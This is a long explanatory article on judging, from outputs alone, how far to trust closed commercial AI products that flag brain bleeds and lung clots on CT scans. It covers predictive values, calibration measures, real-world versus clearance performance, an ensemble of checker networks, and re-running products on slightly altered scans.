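# Estimating Confidence in Closed Medical AI Systems from Their Outputs Alone

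## What a closed medical AI system reveals, and what confidence in its answer means

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to search medical scans for urgent findings, such as bleeding inside the skull or a clot in the arteries of the lungs. Most of these commercial products are closed systems, also known as black boxes. A hospital can see the image and the software's answer, but not the weights (the numbers a neural network learns during training), the training data or the intermediate computations. Confidence estimation for closed systems means judging from outside how likely a particular answer is to be right. At present, this judgement mostly falls to the doctor who reads the scan. *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes clinicians who have to decide on their own which AI outputs are reliable.

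A patient hits her head and has a head CT, a stack of X-ray cross-sections. The hospital's AI product checks the scan for intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), which is bleeding anywhere inside the skull, and returns either "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage". A large bleed is obvious, but a small one can look much like a harmless calcium deposit. The radiologist sees the same word either way and has to decide how much to trust it.

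### How much the user gets to see

Some products show only the label. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied two Aidoc products across the 17 facilities of an American academic health system. One detects pulmonary embolism (PE, a clot lodged in the lung arteries) on scans ordered to check for it, and the other detects it on scans ordered for other reasons. The radiologist gets one yes-or-no flag per examination, and the file Aidoc exported for the study contained the same flags with no further detail.

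Regulation is part of the reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a product class for triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading queue. The class definition allows the software to provide no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. The federal rule behind the class, as published by FindLaw, adds that the device does not direct users' attention to a specific location in the image. A notification can include a small preview image, but the FDA clearance of Aidoc's incidental-embolism product limits the preview to informational use.

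Software sold as a detection aid also marks the slices or region behind its answer. The mark helps radiologists catch a wrong "yes", because they can dismiss the answer in seconds if the mark is on a calcium deposit. A wrong "no" comes without a mark, so they don't have this help in catching it.

Other products return a score, usually between 0 and 1. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a haemorrhage prototype of this type on 2,960 head CTs and examined whether its confidence score could serve as a threshold for clinical use (*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*). Label-only products generally compute such a score but don't show it. The maker picks a cut-off, and if it is 0.5, scans scoring 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "haemorrhage".

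Full access covers the weights, the training data and the intermediate values, and in practice only the developer has it. Much of the research on confidence assumes it. The last layer of a classifier produces one number $z_i$ for each possible answer, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into something with the form of a probability distribution:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

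Penso (2025) explains in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so answers with a softmax value of 0.95 can be correct noticeably less than 95% of the time.

*Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reviews two of several standard remedies, as applied to medical images. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, runs the same image many times and measures how much the answers vary. Deep ensembles train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare or average the results. Penso describes a third remedy, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$, fitted on labelled cases, to make the probabilities less extreme, or more extreme if the network was underconfident.

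Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, put all three under methods that require model internals or retraining. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, likewise hold that the common confidence methods need the training data, the weights or intermediate outputs. For Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles that seems right. For temperature scaling it is too strict. The logarithm of each softmax probability differs from its logit only by a constant that all the classes share, and the constant cancels, so a user can rescale the probabilities directly:

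$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T=2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. A hospital can rescale scores this way without the maker's help if it receives unrounded softmax scores and has a set of labelled scans, but not if it receives only a label.

### What a yes or a no is worth

Makers describe their products by sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it clears. The radiologist's question runs the other way. Given that the product returned "haemorrhage", how likely is a haemorrhage? The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive answers that are correct, answers that question, and the negative predictive value (NPV) does the same for negative answers. Both depend on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of examined patients who have the condition. Writing $Se$ for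 sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, Bayes' formula gives

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{Se\cdot\pi}{Se\cdot\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{NPV}=\frac{Sp\,(1-\pi)}{Sp\,(1-\pi)+(1-Se)\,\pi}$$

Suppose an invented product has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and reads 2,000 head CTs.

| | 5% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a haemorrhage | 100 | 600 |
| Correct "haemorrhage" | 90 | 540 |
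| Missed haemorrhages | 10 | 60 |
| False "haemorrhage" | 95 | 70 |
| Correct "no haemorrhage" | 1,805 | 1,330 |
| PPV | 90/185 = 49% | 540/610 = 89% |
| NPV | 1,805/1,815 = 99.4% | 1,330/1,390 = 95.7% |

The software is identical in both columns, yet a positive answer is right about half the time at 5% prevalence and is fairly reliable at 30%. Fang and colleagues used prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5% because these are close to the rates at Stanford among emergency patients, in-patients and out-patients. A study population with unusually many bleeds makes a product's positive answers look more reliable than they would be in most settings. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* acknowledges this problem in its own cohort, in which 62.7% of patients had a haemorrhage. At that prevalence, the invented product would have a PPV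 of 97%.

The formula simplifies by treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the software. In a quieter clinic, lesions may be smaller or older as well as rarer. In Mansuri and colleagues' embolism data, sensitivity was 87.3% for emergency patients and 83.7% for outpatients, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Confidence that depends only on a yes/no label can take at most two values, the PPV for every "yes" and the NPV for every "no". Mansuri and colleagues measured a PPV of 92.3% and an NPV of 98.4% for Aidoc's dedicated embolism product at a prevalence of 10.7%. Every flagged scan therefore gets 92.3%, whether the flag came from a very large clot or an imaging artefact. A hospital can refine these figures somewhat by keeping separate ones for emergency patients and out-patients, but the extra information comes from the patient's record, and two out-patients with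 the same label still get the same number. Sending the same scan again doesn't help, because a finished network normally returns the same answer.

The information that distinguishes one flagged scan from another is in the image, so the image has to be examined again. Independently trained models can do this, as in the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) that Fang and colleagues built. The closed system can also be run on slightly altered copies of the scan (test-time augmentation), or a radiologist can review it. Estimating confidence "from outputs alone" therefore means using the image but not the system's internals.

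### Calibration, accuracy and error detection

Suppose that a second look of this kind attaches a number to each answer, 90% to one and 60% to another. The numbers are calibrated if the answers marked 90% turn out right 90% of the time, and so on for every other value. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). In Penso's notation, one sorts $n$ cases into bins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ by stated confidence, takes the share of right answers $A_i$ and the average stated confidence $C_i$ in each bin, and computes

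$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,|A_i-C_i|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_t$ and the outcome $o_t$, which here is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-o_t)^2$$

In an invented example, a checker assigns 90% confidence to five of a product's answers, four of which are right, and 60% to another five, two of which are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the upper bin and 0.20 in the lower one. Each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The upper bin has four squared errors of 0.01 and one of 0.81, and the lower bin has two of 0.16 and three of 0.36. These total 2.25, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

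In the table, the ten answers stay the same and only the stated confidence changes. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
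| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Accuracy, meaning how often the product is right, is six out of ten in every row because the answers are the same. Moving from 90% and 60% to 80% and 40% calibrates the probabilities without changing the ranking. (A confidence of 40% in a yes/no answer means that the opposite answer is more likely to be right.) Stating 60% for everything also gives a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help a radiologist decide which of the ten scans to read twice. The PPV is likewise a single number applied to every flagged scan. It is well calibrated over all flagged scans if the hospital measured it on similar patients, but it doesn't help find the wrong flags. Finding them is error detection, which means ranking wrong answers below right ones, and a checker can do this well even when its stated probabilities are far off.

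The Brier score responds to both qualities, so it ranks the constant 60% last even though that forecast's ECE is zero. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Most cases from confident networks fall into the top few bins, so Penso prefers an adaptive version in which each bin holds the same number of cases. Ten cases would also be far too few for a real measurement, since four right out of five is compatible with a true rate of 90%.

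Papers also differ in which probability they check. Penso's ECE uses the confidence in the chosen answer, whereas Le and colleagues' calibration plots compare the predicted probability of disease with the share of patients who have it. For a yes/no task, either probability can be converted to the other, since a 10% probability of haemorrhage means 90% confidence in "no haemorrhage", but the two versions of ECE may differ on the same data.

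Le and colleagues trained their own models to stand in for closed systems. Before any correction, the ECE was 0.051 for haemorrhage and 0.239 for embolism. The embolism figure means an average gap of about 24 percentage points, which is large enough to make the stated probability close to meaningless for a decision about one patient. Their best correction, which combines scores from altered copies of the scan, cut that figure to 0.109. The ability to separate patients with an embolism from patients without one did not improve with it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it began at 0.651, and the learned corrections left it there or slightly lower. Fang and colleagues had a different aim and scored their method on error detection, treating a wrong answer from the closed system as the condition to find.

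### Clearance figures and figures from use

Recent large evaluations give outsiders reason not to skip all this and rely on the sensitivity and specificity in the maker's clearance documents. One is the embolism study. Another is a conference abstract by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which covers 48,208 head CTs, 3,136 of them with a bleed.

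| Product | Sensitivity at clearance | Sensitivity in use | Specificity at clearance | Specificity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 93.6% | 81.5% | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| Embolism, dedicated scans | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.0% or 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Embolism, incidental | 89.7% | 73.5% | 90.1% | 99.8% |

(Mansuri and colleagues give the cleared specificity of the dedicated embolism product as 94.04% in their introduction and 90.1% in their discussion. The figure from use is higher than either.)

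Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that their product did worse in use than at clearance. Its sensitivity clearly fell, but specificity rose in all three products. A stricter cut-off would produce a similar pattern, although the cause can't be determined from either study. At the observed haemorrhage prevalence of 6.5%, Bayes' formula gives a PPV of about 46% and an NPV of 99.5% from the clearance figures, compared with about 69% and 98.7% from the figures in use. A radiologist who relied on the clearance documents would therefore have trusted "haemorrhage" too little and "no haemorrhage" too much. The second error is probably more dangerous, since there were about 580 missed bleeds where the clearance figures predict about 200. The dedicated embolism product shows the same pattern, with about 1.6% of its negative answers wrong instead of the 0.7% implied by its clearance figures.

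These comparisons are rough. The clearance study for the dedicated embolism product had 499 selected cases, and Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals ran the same software version. Both evaluations used radiologists' reports as the ground truth, with a language model, GPT-4o, sorting them into positive and negative. In the embolism study, the radiologists had seen the AI flag before they wrote their reports. This probably makes the product look better than it is, because a flag can prompt a radiologist to report a subtle clot that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Sorting mistakes can make the product look worse, because a negative report that GPT-4o misreads as positive counts as a miss. The embolism study also excluded 9,812 of 40,490 dedicated examinations, nearly a quarter, because the report was undecided or the scan was poor. The 92.3% and 98.4% figures therefore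 apply to scans on which a radiologist could reach a firm conclusion, which are presumably easier.

The drop in sensitivity is not confined to one hospital system. Mansuri and colleagues cite earlier real-world evaluations of the dedicated embolism product that found sensitivities from 63.0% to 96.8%. Because this range is so wide, a hospital would have to measure its own sensitivity before it could state even the two confidence values that a label permits.

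The misses are also concentrated in certain kinds of cases. The haemorrhage product found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm, but 75.2% of small ones and only 66.8% of chronic ones. The dedicated embolism product found 99.3% of saddle emboli, the large clots that straddle the fork of the main lung artery, but 72.9% of clots in the smallest branches that radiologists report on. Its NPV of 98.4% averages over these differences. A "no" from this product nearly rules out a saddle embolus, but is much weaker evidence against a small peripheral clot, which human readers also tend to overlook.

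## The case for checking the answer against independently trained models

A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can ask a colleague to read it independently. If they reach the same conclusion, both have more reason to trust it. The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) automates this check for closed imaging products. Five neural networks that Fang and colleagues trained themselves process the same scan as the product, and each returns its own yes or no. The more of the five that match the product's answer, the more confidence EMM assigns to it. Carey quotes Fang calling the networks an "expert committee" in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

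The second model doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. The invented product from earlier had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 5% prevalence, it returned "haemorrhage" for 185 of 2,000 patients and was wrong about 95 of them. Suppose a second model with the same sensitivity and specificity processes those 185 scans, and its errors are independent of the product's. It returns "haemorrhage" for 90% of the 90 real bleeds and 5% of the 95 other scans.

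| Scans the product labelled "haemorrhage" | Second model: "haemorrhage" | Second model: "no haemorrhage" |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed present | 81 | 9 |
| No bleed | about 5 | about 90 |
| Chance that the product is right | 94% | 9% |

The label alone gave every flagged scan a 49% chance of a bleed. One extra opinion of the same quality splits them into a group at 94% and a group at 9%. Bayes' formula, written in odds, shows where the gain comes from:

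$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Here the last fraction is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so agreement multiplies the odds by 18. This factor holds only if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If one network mistakes a calcium deposit for blood, the other may well do the same, and then the second model agrees with wrong answers more often. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the fraction is 1 and agreement provides no evidence that the answer is right. Real checkers fall between these two cases, and where a particular checker falls has to be measured.

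Other work provides some support for using several separately trained models. When Le and colleagues averaged the haemorrhage probabilities from three such models, the Brier score fell from 0.081 to 0.069, the lowest of any method they tried.

### The five networks and their training data

Fang and colleagues built EMM from 3D convolutional neural networks. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to detect edges, textures and larger patterns, and a 3D network runs the filters across neighbouring slices as well as within each one. The larger of EMM's two versions combines two standard designs, ResNets (with 101 and 152 layers) and DenseNets (with 121, 169 and 201 layers). A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, while a DenseNet feeds every layer the output of all the earlier layers in its block. The networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection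 of ordinary photographs, with the two-dimensional filters extended to three dimensions.

Each network trains on random blocks of 30 consecutive slices. To process a new scan, it moves a 30-slice window along the whole stack and averages the haemorrhage probabilities from the overlapping windows. The average is then converted to a yes or a no. Averaging may be a weakness on scans with many thin slices, because a small bleed can lie inside only a few windows, and those without blood pull the average down.

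The training scans come from a haemorrhage detection contest that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held in 2019. Fang and colleagues used 18,370 of its head CTs, about 41% of which show a bleed. According to RSNA (2020), 60 volunteer neuroradiologists labelled the full collection of 25,312 examinations. Stanford, Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia and the Universidade Federal de São Paulo supplied the examinations.

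The three sites chose their scans differently. According to *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025), São Paulo contributed every brain CT from one year, Stanford an even mix of positive and negative scans, and Jefferson scans whose reports mentioned particular types of bleed. The volunteers' most common labeling error was to mark a single image when the label should have covered more of the scan, and the next most common was to extend a label to images where the bleed was no longer visible. These errors should do less harm to a network that classifies the whole scan than to one that has to identify the right slice.

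Fang and colleagues collected 2,919 head CTs at Stanford for testing, 1,315 with a haemorrhage and 1,604 without. The patients ranged from two months to 104 years old, with a median age of 67. The test scans were separate from the training scans, but some of the training scans also came from Stanford. Results could be worse at a hospital that contributed nothing to the RSNA collection and has different scanners and patients. Stanford HAI also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, and suspects that the training data underrepresent some groups or don't match the test population.

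EMM's five networks checked the answers of two primary models on these scans. One is an FDA-cleared commercial product that Fang and colleagues don't name. It returns a yes or no for haemorrhage and marks suspicious slices, but EMM uses only the yes or no. The other is the open-source program that came second in the RSNA contest. It analyses each slice with a 2D network, then combines the slices with a network designed for sequences. The team retrained this program on half of the RSNA scans and trained EMM on the other half, to imitate a hospital where the product and the networks checking it have learned from different data.

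Nobody outside the company can confirm that the commercial product and the independent models were trained on separate data. Fang and colleagues don't know whether the product's maker also trained on the RSNA scans, but the scans' licence forbids commercial use, which makes it less likely.

The five networks are independently trained only in a limited sense. They differ from the commercial product in design and probably in training data, but they differ from each other only in design, because they share the same scans, labels and preprocessing.

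### From five votes to a confidence category

Let $f$ be the primary model's answer for a scan and $c_1,\dots,c_5$ the answers of the five checkers. The agreement level is the share of checkers that match it:

$$a=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[c_k=f]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ, so $a$ can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The calculation needs no ground truth and nothing from inside the product. It ignores how confident each checker is, so a narrow "haemorrhage" and a near-certain one both count as one vote. The hospital has full access to its own networks and could use their probabilities for finer grading.

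The next step turns the agreement level into one of three confidence categories. The rule depends on which answer the primary model gave.

| Checkers that agree | Agreement level | Primary model: "haemorrhage" | Primary model: "no haemorrhage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | increased | increased |
| 4 | 80% | similar | similar |
| 3 | 60% | similar | similar |
| 2 | 40% | decreased | similar |
| 1 | 20% | decreased | similar |
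| 0 | 0% | decreased | decreased |

"Similar" means the radiologist should trust the answer about as much as she trusts the product in general. According to Carey, she sees the categories as green, yellow and red.

Suppose the product returns "haemorrhage" for a patient with a small bright spot near the skull. Two of five checkers also return "haemorrhage" and the other three return "no haemorrhage". The agreement level is 40%, which for a positive answer means decreased confidence. The radiologist is therefore advised to set the product's answer aside and read the scan as usual.

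For a second patient, the product answers "no haemorrhage". One checker agrees and the other four return "haemorrhage", so the agreement level is 20%. For a negative answer, that still counts as similar confidence. The radiologist sees the same yellow signal as she would if a single checker had disagreed, so she cannot tell from it that four of the five networks found a bleed. If the product had answered "haemorrhage" and one checker had agreed, the category would have been red.

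This asymmetry is deliberate. Fang and colleagues chose the cut-offs with expert radiologists after measuring the product's accuracy at each agreement level. They wanted answers in the top category to be significantly more accurate than the product's answers overall, and answers in the bottom category to be significantly less accurate. When they tried a stricter rule for negative answers, with 20% and 40% agreement also counting as decreased, unnecessary reviews increased. Avoiding those reviews is reasonable in a quiet outpatient clinic but harder to justify in an emergency department, where bleeds are more common and a missed one can kill. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by showing the number of checkers that disagreed next to the colour.

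Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* changes the rule by simplifying it. It says clinicians can have high confidence if a majority of the checkers agree. Under the actual thresholds, agreement from three or four of the five checkers gives only similar confidence, and increased confidence requires all five to agree.

Fang and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of scans to choose the thresholds. If they chose them using the same 2,919 scans they used for testing, the categories will look somewhat better separated than they would on new patients. They got similar results when they applied the same thresholds to the open-source program, so it is less likely that the thresholds happened to suit only one product, although the patients were the same.

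### Results for the FDA-cleared product

The preprint of May 2025 sorts all 2,919 scans by whether the product was right and whether all five checkers agreed with it.

| | "Haemorrhage" | "No haemorrhage" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement, product right | 632 | 847 | 1,479 |
| Full agreement, product wrong | 21 | 117 | 138 |
| Less than full agreement, product right | 151 | 697 | 848 |
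| Less than full agreement, product wrong | 39 | 415 | 454 |
| Total | 843 | 2,076 | 2,919 |

The preprint heads its two columns of counts "ICH positive" and "ICH negative", which could refer to the patient's true condition or to the product's answer. Only the second meaning fits the totals. The test set contains 1,315 patients with a haemorrhage, but the positive counts add up to 843. If the headings refer to the product's answer, the patients with a haemorrhage are those with a correct positive answer or an incorrect negative one, and their counts add up to 1,315 (632 + 151 + 117 + 415). The remaining counts add up to 1,604, the number of patients without a haemorrhage.

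The preprint also calls the lower two groups "partial agreement", but those two groups must include scans on which no checker agreed, because the four groups together cover every scan.

The product's own performance follows from the same counts:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{632+151}{1{,}315}=59.5\%,\qquad \text{Specificity}=\frac{847+697}{1{,}604}=96.3\%$$

This sensitivity and specificity are consistent with another figure that Fang and colleagues report, that 93% of the product's negative answers would be right at 15% prevalence. Bayes' formula also gives 93%.

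The product's sensitivity of 60% is low. It missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, whereas the Aidoc product that Chavoshi and colleagues evaluated found 81.5% of bleeds when in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Neuroradiology*, a 2023 review, cites an evaluation of another commercial product, RAPID ICH, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 95%. Perhaps the Stanford scans included unusually many small or old bleeds, or perhaps the product was weak. In either case, there were many errors for EMM to detect. A better product would make fewer errors, so a larger share of the disagreements would come from mistakes by the checkers.

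Agreement did separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The table shows the share of the product's answers that were right, calculated from the counts.

| Product's answer | All scans | Full agreement | Less than full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Haemorrhage" | 92.9% | 96.8% | 79.5% |
| "No haemorrhage" | 74.4% | 87.9% | 62.7% |

A "haemorrhage" answer was about six times as likely to be wrong when the models did not all agree as when they did (20.5% against 3.2%). A "no haemorrhage" answer was about three times as likely to be wrong without full agreement (37.3% against 12.1%). These percentages apply at the test set's haemorrhage prevalence of 45%.

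Full agreement helped, but much less than in the invented example. It raised the odds that a "no haemorrhage" answer was right from 2.9 to 7.2, a factor of about 2.5, and the factor for "haemorrhage" was about 2.3. A single checker no better than the product could have achieved a factor of 2.4 for negative answers if its mistakes had been unrelated to the product's. Five votes together did hardly better, which means that the checkers often failed on the same scans as the product. They all agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter.

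The preprint gives no sensitivity or specificity for the five networks as haemorrhage detectors, so a hospital cannot compare the ways it might use them. If their majority answer is better than a product that misses 40% of bleeds, the networks might be more useful as a second detector or a replacement for the product than as a way to grade it.

### Which scans get full agreement

Fang and colleagues reviewed all 2,919 scans to see what distinguished high agreement from low. When all five checkers agreed and the product was right, the scan usually showed an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain. When only some agreed, it typically showed a subtle bleed or something that looks like blood on CT, such as a calcium deposit or tumour. The scans where all five agreed but the product was wrong were mostly more extreme examples of these subtle bleeds and lookalikes.

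They then quantified this on a subset of 281 patients, 210 with a haemorrhage and 71 without. For each scan they recorded the volume and type of any bleed, the patient's age, sex and brain volume, the position of the head, and technical settings such as slice thickness and scanner manufacturer. To measure the bleeds, they had a segmentation program outline each one, a radiology resident mark the program's errors, and a trained researcher correct the outlines by hand.

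A separate model, which combines many small decision trees, was then trained to predict from these features whether a scan would get full agreement. Shapley analysis, a method from game theory, measured how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. It calculates how much the prediction changes when a feature becomes available, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

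Among patients with a haemorrhage, the volume of the bleed mattered far more for agreement than any other feature. Agreement was higher for larger bleeds and for bleeds in several compartments of the head at once. Among patients without a haemorrhage, no single feature dominated. Brain volume, age and head rotation mattered most, and features that mimic blood lowered agreement.

The finding about volume is convincing because it fits both the visual inspection and the Aidoc haemorrhage product's tendency to miss small bleeds. The ranking for patients without a bleed is weaker evidence. It comes from 71 scans, 43 of which the team picked because they contained something that mimics blood. Older people also tend to have smaller brains, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of age and brain volume.

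Agreement, then, largely measures how easy the scan is. This is useful because products make most of their errors on hard scans. But a correct "haemorrhage" for a very small bleed will often get a yellow or red signal, and a radiologist who takes red to mean "probably wrong" could dismiss a finding she would have struggled to see without help.

### How many models, how much data, how large

To compare different versions of EMM, Fang and colleagues needed a score that doesn't depend on where the thresholds are. They treated each error of the primary model as the condition to detect. For a given cut-off $t$, EMM flags every answer with an agreement level of $t$ or lower, and four quantities describe how well the flags work:

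- sensitivity: the share of the primary model's wrong answers that EMM flags
- PPV: the share of flagged answers that are wrong
- specificity: the share of right answers that EMM leaves alone
- NPV: the share of unflagged answers that are right

Raising $t$ from 0% traces one curve of sensitivity against PPV and another of specificity against NPV. The areas under these curves are the error-detection sensitivity-PPV area under the curve (ED-SPAUC) and the error-detection specificity-NPV area under the curve (ED-SNAUC). Higher is better for both, and the maximum is 1.

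The count table gives one point on each curve, for the rule that flags any answer without full agreement. Under this rule, EMM flags 1,302 answers, of which 454 are errors, so the PPV is 35%. Those 454 are 77% of the 592 errors, which is the sensitivity. Of the 1,617 unflagged answers, 1,479 are correct, so the NPV is 91%. Those 1,479 are 64% of the 2,327 correct answers, which is the specificity.

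The ED-SPAUC and ED-SNAUC that a checker would get by guessing depend on the product's error rate. If it flagged answers at random, the share of wrong answers among the flagged ones would stay near the overall error rate, so its ED-SPAUC would be about 0.20 on these scans and its ED-SNAUC about 0.80. An ED-SNAUC of 0.85 would therefore be a poor result here, only about 0.05 better than guessing. The error rate also changes with prevalence, so scores are comparable only at the same prevalence.

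With the FDA-cleared product, ED-SPAUC rose as the number of checkers went from one to four and was roughly stable at five, while ED-SNAUC was still rising at five. Part of the gain probably comes from finer grading, since a single checker can only agree or disagree, while five produce six levels of agreement. In the preprint, Fang and colleagues recommend four or five checkers as a starting point. This is more cautious than Stanford HAI's description of four to five as the most effective number, which the experiment doesn't quite support because it didn't test more than five and ED-SNAUC hadn't levelled off.

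The team trained versions of the model on all 18,370 scans and on subsets of 9,185, 4,592 and 918. Performance generally fell with fewer scans, but accounts differ on how many are enough. According to the preprint, the benefit of adding scans starts to level off at about 10,000. Stanford HAI's later brief gives a figure of about a quarter of the data, and Carey, writing about the published version, likewise reports near-optimal results with 4,592. A hospital that has to label its own scans would need to label about twice as many to reach the preprint's figure.

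The smaller version of EMM replaces the three DenseNets with ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers. It keeps the two largest ResNets, so the small and large versions share two of their five members. Large networks generally did best when trained on all the data and worst when trained on 5% of it. This is expected, since a large network can memorise a small training set instead of learning to recognise blood.

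The exception was at 5% prevalence, where small networks trained on only 918 scans did better than the other combinations. Fang and colleagues suggest that large networks trained on the full data had adapted too closely to its 41% prevalence. The smaller training sets had the same prevalence, so this explanation requires that more data and larger networks strengthen the adaptation. The result could also be due to chance, because at the product's sensitivity and specificity, a simulated population of this size with 5% prevalence contains only a little over 90 errors, most of them false positives. If the checkers do overdiagnose bleeds for the reason Fang and colleagues suggest, a hospital could raise the cut-off at which they return "haemorrhage", which is simpler than training smaller networks on less data.

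### The cost of a new set of checkers

EMM needs no labels while it runs, but it needs many to train its networks. The networks can check only one task, so a hospital that wants to monitor an embolism product has to train five more on scans with and without embolisms. The labels cost more than the computing, which Fang and colleagues did on one server with four graphics processors. For haemorrhage, the team could use labels from 60 specialists who had volunteered for a contest. Those scans are free for research but not licensed for commercial use, so a company that wanted to sell a monitoring service would probably need other data.

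The labels used to train the checking models must also match the product's task. The RSNA volunteers marked acute haemorrhages. If a product is meant to flag old bleeds as well, models trained on those labels could disagree with it even when it correctly flags one.

Fang and colleagues expect the labelling problem to shrink because language models can extract diagnoses from existing radiology reports, and networks that have learned general features from unlabelled scans need fewer labelled ones for each new task. Both reasons seem plausible, but labels taken from reports may include some of the product's mistakes if the radiologists saw its answer before writing, as they did in Mansuri and colleagues' embolism study. Checkers trained on those reports would learn to repeat the mistakes, and would then agree with the product when it is wrong. Reports written before the hospital installed the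 product would be safer.

A hospital could also use the trained checkers to track agreement levels over weeks or months. A sudden change might be a sign that the product's performance has shifted, for instance after the hospital buys a new scanner. Fang and colleagues propose this but don't test it. A fall in agreement wouldn't by itself show whether the product or the five checkers had got worse, since the new scanner's images are new to both. The hospital would still need radiologists to label a sample of recent scans to find out.

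## The case for re-running the closed system on altered images

Test-time augmentation (TTA) takes less work than training five networks for every finding. A short program tilts the scan by a few degrees or adds a little noise, sends the altered copy to the closed system, and records whether the answer changes. A slight tilt doesn't change whether the scan shows a bleed, so an answer that changes with the tilt probably rested on weak evidence.

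Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, explain why re-running a classifier on altered images might work. An ordinary accuracy figure is an average over a whole test set, but the user wants to know how accurate the classifier is on one particular scene. One could come close to measuring this with a hundred photographs of the scene, taken from different angles and in different light. A user with only one photograph can make substitutes by shifting it, zooming in or changing the contrast. Bahat and Shakhnarovich take the classifier's softmax values for its chosen answer and use their average over all the copies as the confidence. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and it detected errors well on several collections of everyday images.

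The alterations have to be plausible and leave the right answer unchanged. A slight tilt of a head CT meets both conditions, since patients rarely lie perfectly straight. Heavy blur may change the right answer, because it can erase a very small bleed and make "no haemorrhage" a reasonable answer to the altered scan.

### Counting how often the label survives

If a product returns only a label, there are no softmax values to average, but a hospital can still count. Let $f(x)$ be the product's answer for scan $x$, and let $T_1,\dots,T_K$ be the alterations. The label stability is the share of altered copies that get the same answer as the original:

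$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[f(T_k(x))=f(x)]$$

If the product returns "haemorrhage" for the original and for 15 of 18 copies, $S$ is 83%. The formula is the same as EMM's agreement level, with altered copies in place of independent models.

Label stability can recover some of the confidence information missing from a product that outputs only labels. Two scans might score 0.51 and 0.99 against a cut-off of 0.5. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the first is only 0.04 above the cut-off and the second is 4.6 above it. If small alterations move the log-odds by up to 1 in either direction, the first scan's label will flip on many altered copies and the second's on none, so the hospital can tell the two scans apart without seeing their scores.

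*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this. An alteration can flip the answer only if the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the change in the logits. The paper also tests whether stability adds information beyond the margin, as it could if alterations moved the logits further on wrongly classified images than on correctly classified ones. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement ranked right answers above wrong ones with a probability of 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. On undamaged images, then, stability is mostly a rough measure of the confidence the model already had.

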